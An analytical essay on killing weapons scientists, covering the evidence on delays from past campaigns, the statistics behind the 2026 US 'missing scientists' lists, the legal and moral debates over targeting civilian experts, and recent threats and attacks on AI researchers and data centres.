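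Weapons engineers probably have more in common with inventors than with biologists. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had filed the same number of patent applications, and followed the co-inventors of both. After eight years, the co-inventors of the dead earned 4% less than those of the living, and their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower. Most of the lost output was work they would have done with the dead inventor, and the closest collaborators lost most. The value of working together seemed to grow over several joint projects, so hiring someone equally able would not have restored it at once. But Jaravel and colleagues found no sign that the death disrupted the rest of the firm.

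A study of German companies is less encouraging for an attacker. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths of inventors and again found that surviving collaborators became somewhat less productive. But those who had the same employer as the dead inventor showed no such loss, and they were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think the employer needed someone to carry on the work and gave the obvious candidates more resources and better conditions. A government that wants a weapon has at least as much reason as a company to do the same.

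### What carries over to secret weapons work

These studies measure output in papers and patents, but a weapons programme needs one design that works. Losing an expert delays the programme only if that expert's work was on the critical path, so the economists' percentages can't be converted into months of delay for a bomb.

Secrecy should make the loss of an expert worse. When an eminent biologist dies, strangers can read the published papers and enter the field, but few can take over secret work on a neutron initiator, because the programme must first find them, trust them and show them what their predecessor did. However, a government can order people to move between laboratories and plan for losses. Iran's Amad committee was already worrying about documentation and recruitment in 2003.

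The deaths of star scientists and inventors mostly affected one group at a time and left deputies in place, as did the covert killings in Tehran. The June 2025 strikes were more like the Nazi dismissals, in which departments could lose several people at once. Waldinger's finding that departments recovered slowly is therefore more relevant to Iran's 2025 losses than the German companies' success in filling gaps. The comparison is still loose, because most of the men Israel killed were close to retirement.

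The economists measured only the effect of losing expertise. An assassination, unlike a fatal heart attack, can also frighten the victim's colleagues into resigning or persuade a parliament to expand the programme. The economists' results suggest that a well-staffed organisation can usually absorb the loss of one expert, but that losing a whole group of specialists at once can do lasting damage.

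### The cases side by side

The table compares the main campaigns. The delays are rough judgements and, unless otherwise noted, include only those caused by attacks on people, not by damage to buildings.

| Campaign | Experts killed | Substitutes | Stage of the programme | Covert or open | Bystanders killed | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peenemünde, 1943 | 2 senior engineers | Experienced teams | Rocket had flown, production being prepared | Open | About 700 | 1–2 months of disruption, little of it from the deaths | Already at war |
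| Germans in Egypt, 1962–63 | No engineers; 1 supplier abducted and reportedly killed | Few, in a team of about 20 | Rockets flew but lacked guidance | Covert | 5 | Unclear, probably small | None known |
| Iraq's reactor, 1979–81 | 1, perhaps 3 | French engineers | Reactor under construction | Covert | None confirmed | None visible | None known |
| Gerald Bull, 1990 | 1 | No successor | Test gun built, big gun in parts | Covert | None | Project ended, but customs seized the barrel | None known |
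| Iran, 2007–2020 | 5, perhaps 6 | Colleagues and students | Enrichment growing, weapons project officially over | Covert | Few | None visible in enrichment; unknown in weapons design | Failed attacks on Israeli missions |
| Iran, 2025–26 | About 20, by Israel's count | Many scientists, fewer with weapons experience | Large uranium stock, no known bomb project | Open | Up to 71 in five strikes of June 2025 | Disputed; about 6 months for the June 2025 strikes as a whole | Missiles, one of which hit a research institute |
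| Russian arms makers, 2024–26 | 1 or 2 | Many competing firms; fewer in missile guidance | Weapons already in use | Covert | 1 driver | None visible | Already at war |

Seven campaigns with uncertain results are too few for statistics, but they do help to show when a killing is likely to cause delay.

The supergun is the only project in the table that ended soon after an attack, and the only one where nobody could replace the expert who was killed. Egypt's rocket programme was nearly as short of experts, but its senior engineers survived the attacks, so the case can't show what killing them would have done.

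The stage of the work matters too. Walter Thiel and Shatsky died when their designs were already flying, whereas Bull died before his team had solved the problems of the big gun. An attacker would therefore do the most harm by striking early, but that is when it knows least about who will turn out to be important.

The simple model of delay also implies that killing experts together with their potential replacements would set a program back longer than killing the experts alone. The strikes of June 2025 came closest to this, but outsiders can't separate the effect of the killings from that of the damage to Iran's enrichment plants.

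A gunman cannot kill a whole group of experts in one night, and Britain and Israel both bombed homes to attempt it. The covert campaigns killed far fewer bystanders, but they also reached only one or two experts at a time, which gave the programme time to recover. An attacker that wants a long delay will therefore probably have to accept more civilian deaths, although Peenemünde shows that killing hundreds of people does not guarantee any delay.

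Direct retaliation was mostly weak or misdirected. Iran did more harm to the attackers' aims by enriching more uranium and restricting inspections.

Projects that depend on one person, as Bull's did, are usually small, and small projects seldom threaten another country's existence. The programmes that frighten governments most tend to have hundreds of staff, as Tobey argued. A state would gain most by attacking a programme that was both dangerous and dependent on very few people, but none of these campaigns clearly targeted one.

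### False patterns

People can also see a campaign where there isn't one. In early 2026, Americans on social media began circulating lists of scientists who had died or disappeared, and suggested that somebody was eliminating people who knew nuclear or space secrets. Donald Trump called the matter "pretty serious stuff". In April the FBI took over the search for links between the cases, and the House Oversight Committee also opened an inquiry, according to Scientific American's *FBI investigating possible links between deaths and disappearances*.

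The number of cases varied by source. CBS News' *FBI investigating deaths and disappearances of staff at secretive government laboratories* covered ten cases. By May there were 11 or perhaps 12, according to Scientific American's *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's “missing scientists” cases*, and PolitiFact found 14 names in social media posts.

Ten or so dead and missing researchers sounds like a lot until one works out how many deaths to expect anyway. This expected number is called the base rate. Suppose that the laboratories, agencies and contractors involved employ 100,000 people, and that 3 to 4 in every 1,000 die each year. Over four years, the expected number of deaths is:

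$$100{,}000 \times 0.003 \times 4 = 1{,}200 \quad\text{to}\quad 100{,}000 \times 0.004 \times 4 = 1{,}600$$

Even if all 14 people had died, they would make up about 1% of the expected deaths.

The assumed death rate is reasonable. heise online's *Eleven dead researchers, a supposed pattern* uses 4 per 1,000 a year. In *The UAP “Body Count” Doesn’t Add Up*, West expects about 4,000 deaths in 22 months among 700,000 American aerospace and nuclear workers with top secret clearance, or 3.1 per 1,000 a year. West's figures also imply about 20 homicides and 55 suicides over four years in a workforce of 100,000. Two of the ten people in the CBS report were homicide victims.

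The number of staff is more open to argument, because nobody who drew up a list said in advance which workplaces counted. CBS News put the staff of the facilities in question at more than 20,000. Using 20,000 instead of 100,000 lowers the expected deaths to between 240 and 320, which is still far more than the list contains. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, applied the death rate of the whole population to all two million American researchers and got 73,000 deaths in four years. That is too high, since the rate includes the very old, but even 3 deaths per 1,000 a year would give 24,000.

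The list also looks more striking than it should because people chose the names after the deaths and disappearances. West compares this to shooting at a wall and then painting a target around the holes. With no fixed rule about jobs, places or dates, people could add any case that sounded suspicious. The ten cases included an administrative assistant at Los Alamos, a property custodian and a general who had retired more than 12 years earlier. PolitiFact found no evidence for the popular claim that nearly all of the people involved had worked together.

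Base rates can't rule out foul play in individual cases, because the total would look just as ordinary if a foreign state had murdered one person on the list. Death rates also don't measure how many people normally disappear, and half of the ten cases were disappearances, four of them in New Mexico within about a year. Current and former officials at the Department of Energy called the pattern "eyebrow raising". It made sense for the police to examine each case, as long as they did not treat the length of the list as evidence.

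Investigators have not reported a plot, and people close to the investigations told CBS News that they saw no links between the cases. One of the dead, an MIT physicist, was killed by a former classmate who had carried out a mass shooting at Brown University the day before. Police charged a man with murdering another, an astrophysicist in California. In April the government had not "found anything alarming yet", according to *Federal government launches broad probe into mysterious disappearances and deaths* (Ma, 2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Fox News that month that some of the people were not scientists, and promised a final report soon.

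Some of the cases remain open. In June, New Mexico authorities identified remains that a hiker had found as those of a missing Los Alamos employee (Kamman, 2026, *Missing Nuclear Lab Worker Found Dead in New Mexico Forest*). The retired general, Neil McCasland, was still missing in early December.

An enemy would also have little reason to choose these victims. Scott Roecker, a former American nuclear security official, told CBS News that Iran could achieve "nothing strategic" by killing 10 or 20 American nuclear scientists, because the United States has thousands. Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said he would be more suspicious if the victims had all worked on one project or weapons system. Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* argues that the victims' unrelated fields and different levels of access do not fit a coordinated campaign.

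The Iranian killings did pass Rodgers's test. On one morning in November 2010, bombs in Tehran hit two veterans of the same weapons project. Such bombings do not happen by chance, so no base rate was needed to recognise them as attacks. Ardeshir Hosseinpour's death in 2007 is much harder to judge. A programme with thousands of employees will lose some to accidents and illness every year, and a researcher who counts each odd death as a possible assassination will overestimate the length of the campaign.

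Similar lists exist for other countries. In Britain, the deaths of 25 defence scientists and engineers between 1982 and 1990, many connected with GEC-Marconi, aroused suspicion. IBTimes UK's *China Scientist Deaths Resurface After Multiple US Cases* reports at least nine deaths in recent years among Chinese experts in military AI, hypersonic weapons and space defence. Nobody can tell whether nine deaths is unusual without knowing how many such experts China has, and how old those who died were and how each of them died.

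## Whether scientists may lawfully or justly be killed

The law on killing a weapons scientist depends first on whether the attacker is at war with the scientist's country. In peacetime such a killing is nearly always illegal. In an armed conflict each side may kill the other's soldiers, but most weapons scientists are civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether they can lose a civilian's protection because of their work. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who knowingly builds a weapon for an unjust purpose keeps a moral right not to be killed for it.

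### Killing in peacetime

International human rights law forbids states from killing arbitrarily. Outside an armed conflict, their agents may generally kill only if nothing less will stop an imminent threat to someone's life. An engineer driving to work poses no such threat, even if the weapon he is designing could kill thousands of people in three years' time. Killing him in another country also violates that country's sovereignty, and its courts would treat the killers as murderers.

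The attacking state may claim self-defence, which the UN Charter allows. But a claim of self-defence against Iraq would not have entitled any state to shoot Gerald Bull in Belgium, because Belgium was not threatening anyone.

American presidents have banned assassination by executive order since 1976, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War*. The orders never defined the word, so Parks, an army lawyer, tried to in *Memorandum of Law* (1989). He wrote that in peacetime even private citizens are entitled to immunity from deliberate violence by another country's agents. He allowed military force against people who pose an immediate threat to Americans or to national security, but his examples were pirates, bandits, guerrillas and terrorists, not scientists.

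The line between peace and war mattered in June 2025 because Israel killed nine Iranian scientists in its opening strikes. Some scholars think that a first strike starts an armed conflict but that the law of armed conflict does not cover the strike itself. If they are right, the killings had to meet the peacetime standard, and almost certainly failed it. Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that the law of armed conflict covers the first strike too. He doubts that the two countries were already in an armed conflict because of their attacks on each other in October 2024, since more than six months had passed without fighting.

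The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) notes that human rights law continues to apply during a war. However, the law of armed conflict then largely determines which killings are arbitrary. In a statement on ReliefWeb, a group of UN experts described the killing of both scientists and military commanders in Iran as extrajudicial. Commanders are lawful targets in any war, so the experts seem to have been objecting to the attack on Iran as a whole, and their statement does little to clarify whether scientists are lawful targets.

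### Three tests for civilians in war

A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target at any time, even at a desk. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, of Ruhr University Bochum, write in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh did research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but that nobody has confirmed this for the scientists Israel killed in June 2025. If those scientists were civilians, Israel could lawfully target them only while they were taking a *direct part in hostilities*. This rule appears in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that neither Israel nor Iran has ratified, but most lawyers think the rule binds every state.

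The treaty does not define direct participation. Lawyers usually start from *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009 after five years of expert meetings. Under the guidance, a civilian loses protection only through an act that passes three tests.

The *threshold of harm* requires that the act be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm need not have happened yet. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who took part in the expert meetings, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that a nuclear weapons designer meets this threshold, because an enemy has to plan around a bomb even if nobody uses it. This argument is persuasive when a programme is close to success, but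 less so when the government has not decided to build a bomb, which is how American intelligence agencies saw Iran in 2025.

Most weapons designers' work does not meet the requirement of *direct causation*. The harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a specific military operation that causes the harm. A designer's calculations lead to harm only after other people have produced the uranium, built the bomb, fitted it to a missile, given an order and fired. The guidance lists scientific research and design, along with making and transporting weapons, as examples of indirect participation.

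The ICRC set such a strict test because much of the population helps the army in a modern war, for instance by growing its food or repairing its roads, and few civilians would keep their protection if indirect help counted. The ICRC therefore distinguishes doing harm from building up the capacity to do it. How much the army needs someone does not determine whether that person takes a direct part in hostilities. A lookout in an ambush takes a direct part even if the attackers could have managed without him, but a worker in an ammunition factory does not, even if the army badly needs the shells.

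Weapons work can still become direct participation in hostilities when it is part of a specific operation. In 1945 civilian physicists from Los Alamos went to the Pacific island of Tinian to help assemble the atomic bombs for the attacks on Japan. Under the ICRC's tests, they would probably have been lawful targets while they did so, but their colleagues who had designed the bombs and stayed in New Mexico would not.

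*Belligerent nexus* means that the act must be designed to help one side in the conflict and harm the other. A scientist who knowingly designs a bomb for use against the enemy meets this requirement, even if the government forces him to do it, because the requirement concerns the purpose of the work. A physicist whose general research happens to help the programme does not meet it. In the ICRC's view, neither does someone who is completely unaware of playing a part in the fighting.

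Even a civilian who meets all three tests loses protection only while participating. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 Iran war explains that lawyers disagree about how to measure that time when someone participates repeatedly. The disagreement matters for Israel's strikes on homes at night, because a designer asleep at home is not working on weapons at that moment. An attacker could more easily defend bombing a weapons laboratory during working hours. Civilians inside a lawful target risk being killed in an attack on it, but the attacker must still count them when judging whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

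### The doubt about decisive experts

According to a footnote in the guidance, the experts at the meetings generally regarded civilian scientists as protected. Some doubted whether this could hold in an extreme case, where one civilian's expertise was so exceptional that it might decide the war. The footnote gives the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Schmitt cites the footnote as number 121, but it is number 122 in both the book and the journal version.

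The doubt came up at a meeting in 2006. According to the record Zwanenburg quotes, several experts insisted that the consensus since that war had been that even nuclear weapons experts kept their protection, whatever their value. Another expert agreed with the general rule but questioned whether it held in extreme cases. Schmitt remembers the idea that context matters gaining "a fair degree of traction", while Zwanenburg concludes that most of the experts rejected an exception. Both may be right, since the idea could have gained some support without persuading most of the experts.

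The exception for scientists whose expertise could decide a war would be hard to apply even if states accepted it. By American estimates, the June 2025 war ended well before Iran could have built a bomb, so no designer's expertise could have decided that war, though it might have decided a later one. An attacker would also have to know whose expertise was decisive, and the Americans wrongly believed that Heisenberg's was.

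### What Parks actually wrote

Parks went further than the footnote and offered a rule of thumb for wartime, that a civilian is more likely to be a lawful target if the government keeps him out of the army because his civilian job is worth more to the war effort. His main example was scientists in "key positions" in a vital weapons programme. He noted that civilians made up more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's personnel and wrote that their work had made them liable to attack. Taken literally, that claim would include typists and construction workers, which is hard to reconcile with "key positions". He also cited the bombing of Peenemünde, which he dated to September 1944, more than a year too late.

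Parks expressly wrote in his memorandum that it was not a statement of policy, but later writers have made it sound more official than it is. Dumont and Budelmann, apparently relying on Parks, say that the United States describes key weapons scientists as "quasi-combatants". Parks used the term for any civilians whom a state decides to treat as targets. He said that where to draw the line had usually been a matter of policy, that experts disagreed about it, and that no treaty settled it. He was firmest in a 1990 article, quoted by Schmitt, where he called civilians who worked on radar and rockets in the Second World War "far more combatants than civilians".

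The current American manual on the law of war is less explicit. Its examples of direct participation, as Just Security lists them, include carrying out attacks, operating weapons and passing on information about targets, but not designing weapons. However, the manual tells commanders to consider how much an activity contributes to the enemy's war effort, so an argument like Parks's remains possible.

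### Schmitt and his critics

Schmitt would decide each case by how close the programme is to a weapon, how much the weapon would change the war, whether the enemy could deliver it and how critical the scientist's own work is. In doubtful cases he prefers to find direct participation in hostilities. He thinks that soldiers will stop respecting a law that protects people deeply involved in fighting them, and that defining participation broadly encourages other civilians to stay away from the fighting. The usual reply is that an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, because otherwise a mistake kills someone who had done nothing to lose protection.

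Schmitt says he does not have enough facts to judge the strikes of June 2025 but leans towards thinking them lawful. His analysis assumes that the scientists were important to the rapid development of a bomb, and he mentions media reports that Iran could have had one within weeks. Neither the American agencies' assessment nor the International Atomic Energy Agency's reports supported such an urgent account. If the media reports were wrong, the answers to Schmitt's own questions count against the strikes.

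Zwanenburg thinks the killings seem to have broken the law because the scientists were civilians who were not taking a direct part in hostilities. Dumont and Budelmann go further and call the deliberate killing of such scientists a war crime. They claim an "overwhelming consensus" of academic experts, but the footnote says only "generally". On the public evidence, the critics have the better case. Design work is not direct participation under the ICRC's tests, and under Schmitt's looser approach it would count only if a bomb was nearly ready, though Israel could have secret evidence that one was.

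Governments that favor Parks's rule must also accept its use by an enemy, because the law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. If Israel may kill Iranian bomb designers at home under the rule, Iran may do the same to bomb designers in Israel or New Mexico.

### Moral liability

Soldiers on both sides of a war may lawfully kill each other, whatever they are fighting for. In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that whether they may do so morally depends on their cause. In his view, people are *liable* to be killed, meaning that killing them would not violate their rights, if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and killing them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. A soldier who resists an unjust invasion is not liable, but a civilian who helped bring it about may be. McMahan's examples of such civilians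 include the United Fruit Company executives who pressed the American government to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954.

In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), Cécile Fabre also thinks that civilians can be liable to be killed, but stresses the size of each person's contribution. Most taxpayers and factory workers contribute too little to an unjust war to lose their right to life, while a chief weapons designer may contribute more than any single soldier.

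There is a strong case that the rocket engineers at Peenemünde were morally liable to attack, because they knowingly built a weapon for an aggressor to fire at cities. Physicists who joined Los Alamos to build the bomb before Hitler could would not have been liable to a German attack, though the law treats the two groups alike. The Iranian case is harder to judge, because a bomb meant only to deter an invasion might not threaten anyone unjustly, and a designer cannot know what a future leader will do with it.

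Uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on McMahan's argument. An attacker that is 70% sure that each of ten suspects is a bomb designer should expect three of them to be innocent if it kills all ten. It also needs good reason to think that the deaths will help, so the poor record of most past campaigns counts against such killings morally as well as strategically.

Coercion can reduce a scientist's responsibility even when it does not affect the ICRC's test. A scientist in the position of Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom Saddam Hussein had jailed, cannot freely resign. McMahan would not automatically excuse him, because someone acting under threat can still be partly responsible for a grave danger to others. But killing him is much harder to justify than killing a volunteer.

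Much nuclear research also has peaceful uses. In *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, the physicist Qaiumzadeh (2025) notes that Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari both represented Iran at SESAME, a research centre where Iranians and Israelis work together. Both men had also worked on the Amad Plan, so their peaceful work does not prove them innocent. Qaiumzadeh objects to killing scientists for their expertise. McMahan's argument does not justify this either, since knowing how to build a bomb threatens nobody until someone uses that knowledge. For the same reason, it does not justify killing doctoral students because they might one day replace a designer.

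The scientists' families have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. Iran's government says that the spouses and children of at least four scientists died in June 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Council document. The Council's investigators are also looking at a strike that killed at least 42 people at a Tehran apartment block that reportedly housed nuclear scientists. They have not reached a legal conclusion because they lack evidence about the intended target and the casualties. An attacker can defend such deaths only as a lesser evil, by showing that the strike prevented something far worse and that there was no safer way to prevent it. That is very hard to show when the scientist is replaceable or the bomb is years away.

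### An engineer at an AI company

Qaiumzadeh asks what would then stop rival powers from targeting AI researchers in Silicon Valley. In peacetime, the law that protected Bull would protect them too. In a war, military contractors and their staff, including engineers, remain civilians under the ICRC guidance unless the armed forces formally incorporate them or give them a continuing combat role.

The engineer's protection then depends on the job. The table applies the ICRC's tests and, for comparison, an approach like Schmitt's.

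| Engineer's work | ICRC's tests | Approach like Schmitt's |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a general model that the army also buys | Protected | Probably protected |
| Adapts the model for weapons, but for no particular operation | Protected | Depends on how critical and how urgent the work is |
| Uses the model to pick targets during an attack | Lawful target while doing so | Lawful target |

Training a general-purpose AI model fails the test of direct causation because it at most builds up an army's capacity. It also fails the test of belligerent nexus because a product for millions of civilian customers is not designed to harm an enemy. By contrast, the ICRC counts computer specialists who fly drones by remote control as direct participants, along with people who identify targets or analyse intelligence for attacking forces. An engineer who keeps the targeting software running while the aircraft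 are in the air might also count, but one who fixes a bug for next month's release probably does not.

The hardest case is an AI faction that depends on a few engineers. If only five people can repair the system that runs an army's air defences, their expertise may be as decisive as that of the wartime nuclear experts in the footnote. Their work can also take effect sooner, since a software update may reach the front within hours, while a bomb takes years to design. On the ICRC's view, they would still keep their protection unless the update was part of a specific operation. The answers to Schmitt's questions about urgency and importance would favour treating them as targets.

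The company's data centre has less legal protection than its staff. Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could meet that standard even if most of its customers were civilians. An enemy would have a better legal case for bombing the building than for killing the engineers at home, though it would have to weigh the expected deaths of any civilian staff inside and the loss of services to other customers.

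## Threats and attacks on AI researchers so far

No government is known to have killed anyone for doing AI research. The closest case is the killing of Mikhail Shatsky, who reportedly promoted the use of AI in Russian drones but worked mainly on missiles. Iranian officials and media have named three AI specialists among the scientists they say Israel has killed since June 2025, but the evidence is weak in each case.

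Attacks on the buildings and machines that AI needs are much better documented than attacks on its researchers. In spring 2026 an air strike destroyed servers at Iran's leading engineering university, and Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

### Two deaths in Tehran

Majid Tajan Jari was a young university teacher who worked on expert systems and other industrial software. An Iranian news agency, quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security, reported that a building across from his home in Tehran exploded on a Friday during the June 2025 war, and that he died of his injuries in hospital. The Institute does not know whether Israel meant to kill him. He was probably a bystander, since Israeli planners had prepared their strikes on scientists precisely enough to target individual apartments and were unlikely to hit the wrong building.

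In the other case, an Iranian government letter protesting the deaths of scientists lists Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old engineer, as a "leading AI specialist". Media reports instead named a Mahdi Zakerian Amiri. The Institute found an international relations expert by that name, but no sign that he had died. Journalists may have mixed up the two men.

Neither AI specialist is on the Israeli army's list of eleven scientists killed in that war. Israel was eager to publicise its successes, so their absence is some evidence that it was not targeting them. But the list covered only nuclear scientists, so it might have omitted someone killed for other military work.

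### The death of Ali Ehsanian

Ehsanian, an Iranian electrical engineer who had worked on machine learning and wireless networks, died in Nice in the spring of 2026. He had cooperated with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020. *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026), published by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, presents his death as part of an Israeli campaign against Iranian science.

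*Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports a channel's claim that all the evidence in the case pointed to the Mossad. The channel gave no details of how the man died and acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation. It also said that French police had not confirmed a murder inquiry and that prosecutors had named no suspects.

Even the date of Ehsanian's death is uncertain. Press TV said that he died on 28 March and that his family buried him nearly six weeks later, but Iranian networks reported the burial on 11 June, almost eleven weeks after 28 March. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Ehsanian died in April. A death at the very end of April would fit both Baghaei's remark and the six-week gap before the burial. It would also fall after the truce of 7 April, when an Israeli assassination in France would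 have been a bigger political risk than during the war.

Baghaei linked the case to the murders of two other Iranians in France and spoke of racism, which suggests a racist attack rather than an Israeli assassination. Ehsanian's junior position doesn't rule out Israeli involvement, since an Israeli source said in 2026 that the targets in Iran included people who might replace senior scientists. So far, nobody has published evidence that Israel killed him, or even that he was murdered.

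### The strike on Sharif University

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, an air strike hit the computing centre at Tehran's Sharif University of Technology, often called Iran's MIT. In an open letter published by the university, its president blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades.

An economics professor at Tehran's Sharif University told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down and that the students had already left (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). Hearst writes in Middle East Eye that buildings that housed an AI centre were damaged and that no casualties were reported. About 30 Iranian universities were attacked during the war.

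It is less clear that the attackers chose the centre because of AI. According to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), the centre supported Iran's national AI platform but also ran other digital services. Israel had said it would attack what it called military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The strike did not come during working hours in term time, when more of Sharif's AI researchers would probably have been there, which suggests that the target was the computers.

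Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, sees the strike as part of the collapse of the old idea that universities are off limits in war. Much AI research is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. For example, a method for recognising objects in photographs can also help a drone find a tank. If dual use were enough to justify an attack, nearly every large computer science department would be a potential target.

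Sharif still has people to do AI research. In late November, Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) reported that a new centre had opened there. An opening ceremony covered by state media doesn't show that the university has recovered its data or replaced its servers, which is hard to do under sanctions. But a new building would have been much less useful if the same strike had killed the centre's staff.

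### Iranian threats and the Gulf data centres

Iran hit Amazon's data centres within days of the war's start. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Tom's Hardware reports in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

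Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, which most could do because software and data are easy to copy. Chan described the disruption as local and limited, but it was serious for customers who stayed. Amazon later said that the region could not "reliably support customer applications", according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

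On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards also threatened the companies' staff, naming 18 firms and telling employees to leave their workplaces "to preserve their lives", according to Business Recorder's *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026). They said that from the next evening they would destroy a company facility for every further assassination in Iran. The Guards justified the threats by calling American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*.

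The list does not seem aimed at the people who matter most to AI. It included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also Boeing and the bank JPMorgan. It left out OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, even though Iran had already bombed Amazon's buildings. The warning to leave applied to receptionists as well as engineers, and the Guards extended it to anyone living within a kilometre.

Tom's Hardware reports that 13% of Nvidia's workforce is in Israel, where the company has its second-largest research centre. Engineers there were within range of Iranian missiles, whether or not Iran was targeting them.

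Some of what followed is confirmed and some is only an Iranian claim:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Three Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| Late March | Amazon's Bahrain region | Amazon confirmed a disruption after drone activity |
| 1 April | Amazon's operations in Bahrain | An unnamed source reported damage; Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack |
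| 2 April | Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran claimed a strike; Dubai denied it |

Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, relays the Financial Times account of damage on 1 April. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* adds that Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecommunications company that works with Amazon. So the first reported strike after the deadline damaged a company that was not on the list. None of these accounts reports an engineer's death.

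Iran has kept making threats since the truce. In an October interview with Press TV (*If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026), Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centres and AI sites across the region. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that he repeated the threat on 30 November and spoke of causing the "greatest economic crisis of the century", referring to Americans' savings and investments. If he means it, Iran wants to destroy expensive property, and killing the people who run it would be incidental.

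### Attacks by individuals

The people who have attacked AI's leaders and supporters in the United States appear to have acted alone or in very small groups. On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported finding a list of names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

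Two days later, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, allegedly towards the same house, a charge that suggests carelessness as much as an attack.

Earlier that week, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a new data centre. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Gibson has no technical role in AI, but people knew about his vote and could find his house.

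These attackers seem to have picked people they blamed. Altman is one of the most famous people in the industry, and OpenAI would have had other executives to run it if he had died. A state trying to delay a rival's AI would instead want to know who could fix a failed training run, and that person may be unknown outside the company. Some attackers may want to slow AI down as well as punish people, particularly if they expect AI to kill everyone.

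Less famous researchers have been attacked before. Theodore Kaczynski, who hated modern technology, sent or planted 16 bombs over 17 years, killing three people and injuring 23. His targets included computer scientists and geneticists. From the 1980s, animal rights extremists sent letter bombs to university scientists and harassed them for years, and some of the scientists gave up their research out of fear. Similar threats could drive AI researchers out of their field, since most have far less protection than their chief executives and have skills that are in demand for safer work.

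Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, but very few of them have attacked anyone. Companies spent more on guards after two incidents in one week, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

### Frazier's argument about talent

The most developed argument that AI experts need state protection appeared less than three weeks after the first killings in Tehran. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, lists five inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. The United States restricts chip exports, companies guard their data and algorithms with cybersecurity and trade secret law, and the government has long treated power stations as worth defending. Frazier argues that talent, however, is "dangerously exposed".

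Frazier's best evidence that AI experts are hard to replace is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025. About 200 researchers worked on the models, and Hoover Institution research found that about a quarter of them had spent time at American universities. Frazier suggests that the United States could have delayed the company by stopping those roughly 50 researchers from going home, though he does not recommend it.

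DeepSeek's team of 200 was small for what it achieved, but it was still four times as large as the group of fifty good nuclear weapons designers that the United States was thought to have in the late 1980s. The figure of 200 also counts the whole team, some of whom must have mattered more than others. The Hoover finding that 50 of them had been to American universities implies that about 150 had not, which suggests that China could train most of such a team itself. Losing those 50 at once would certainly have hurt, but nobody knows whether they were the hardest to replace.

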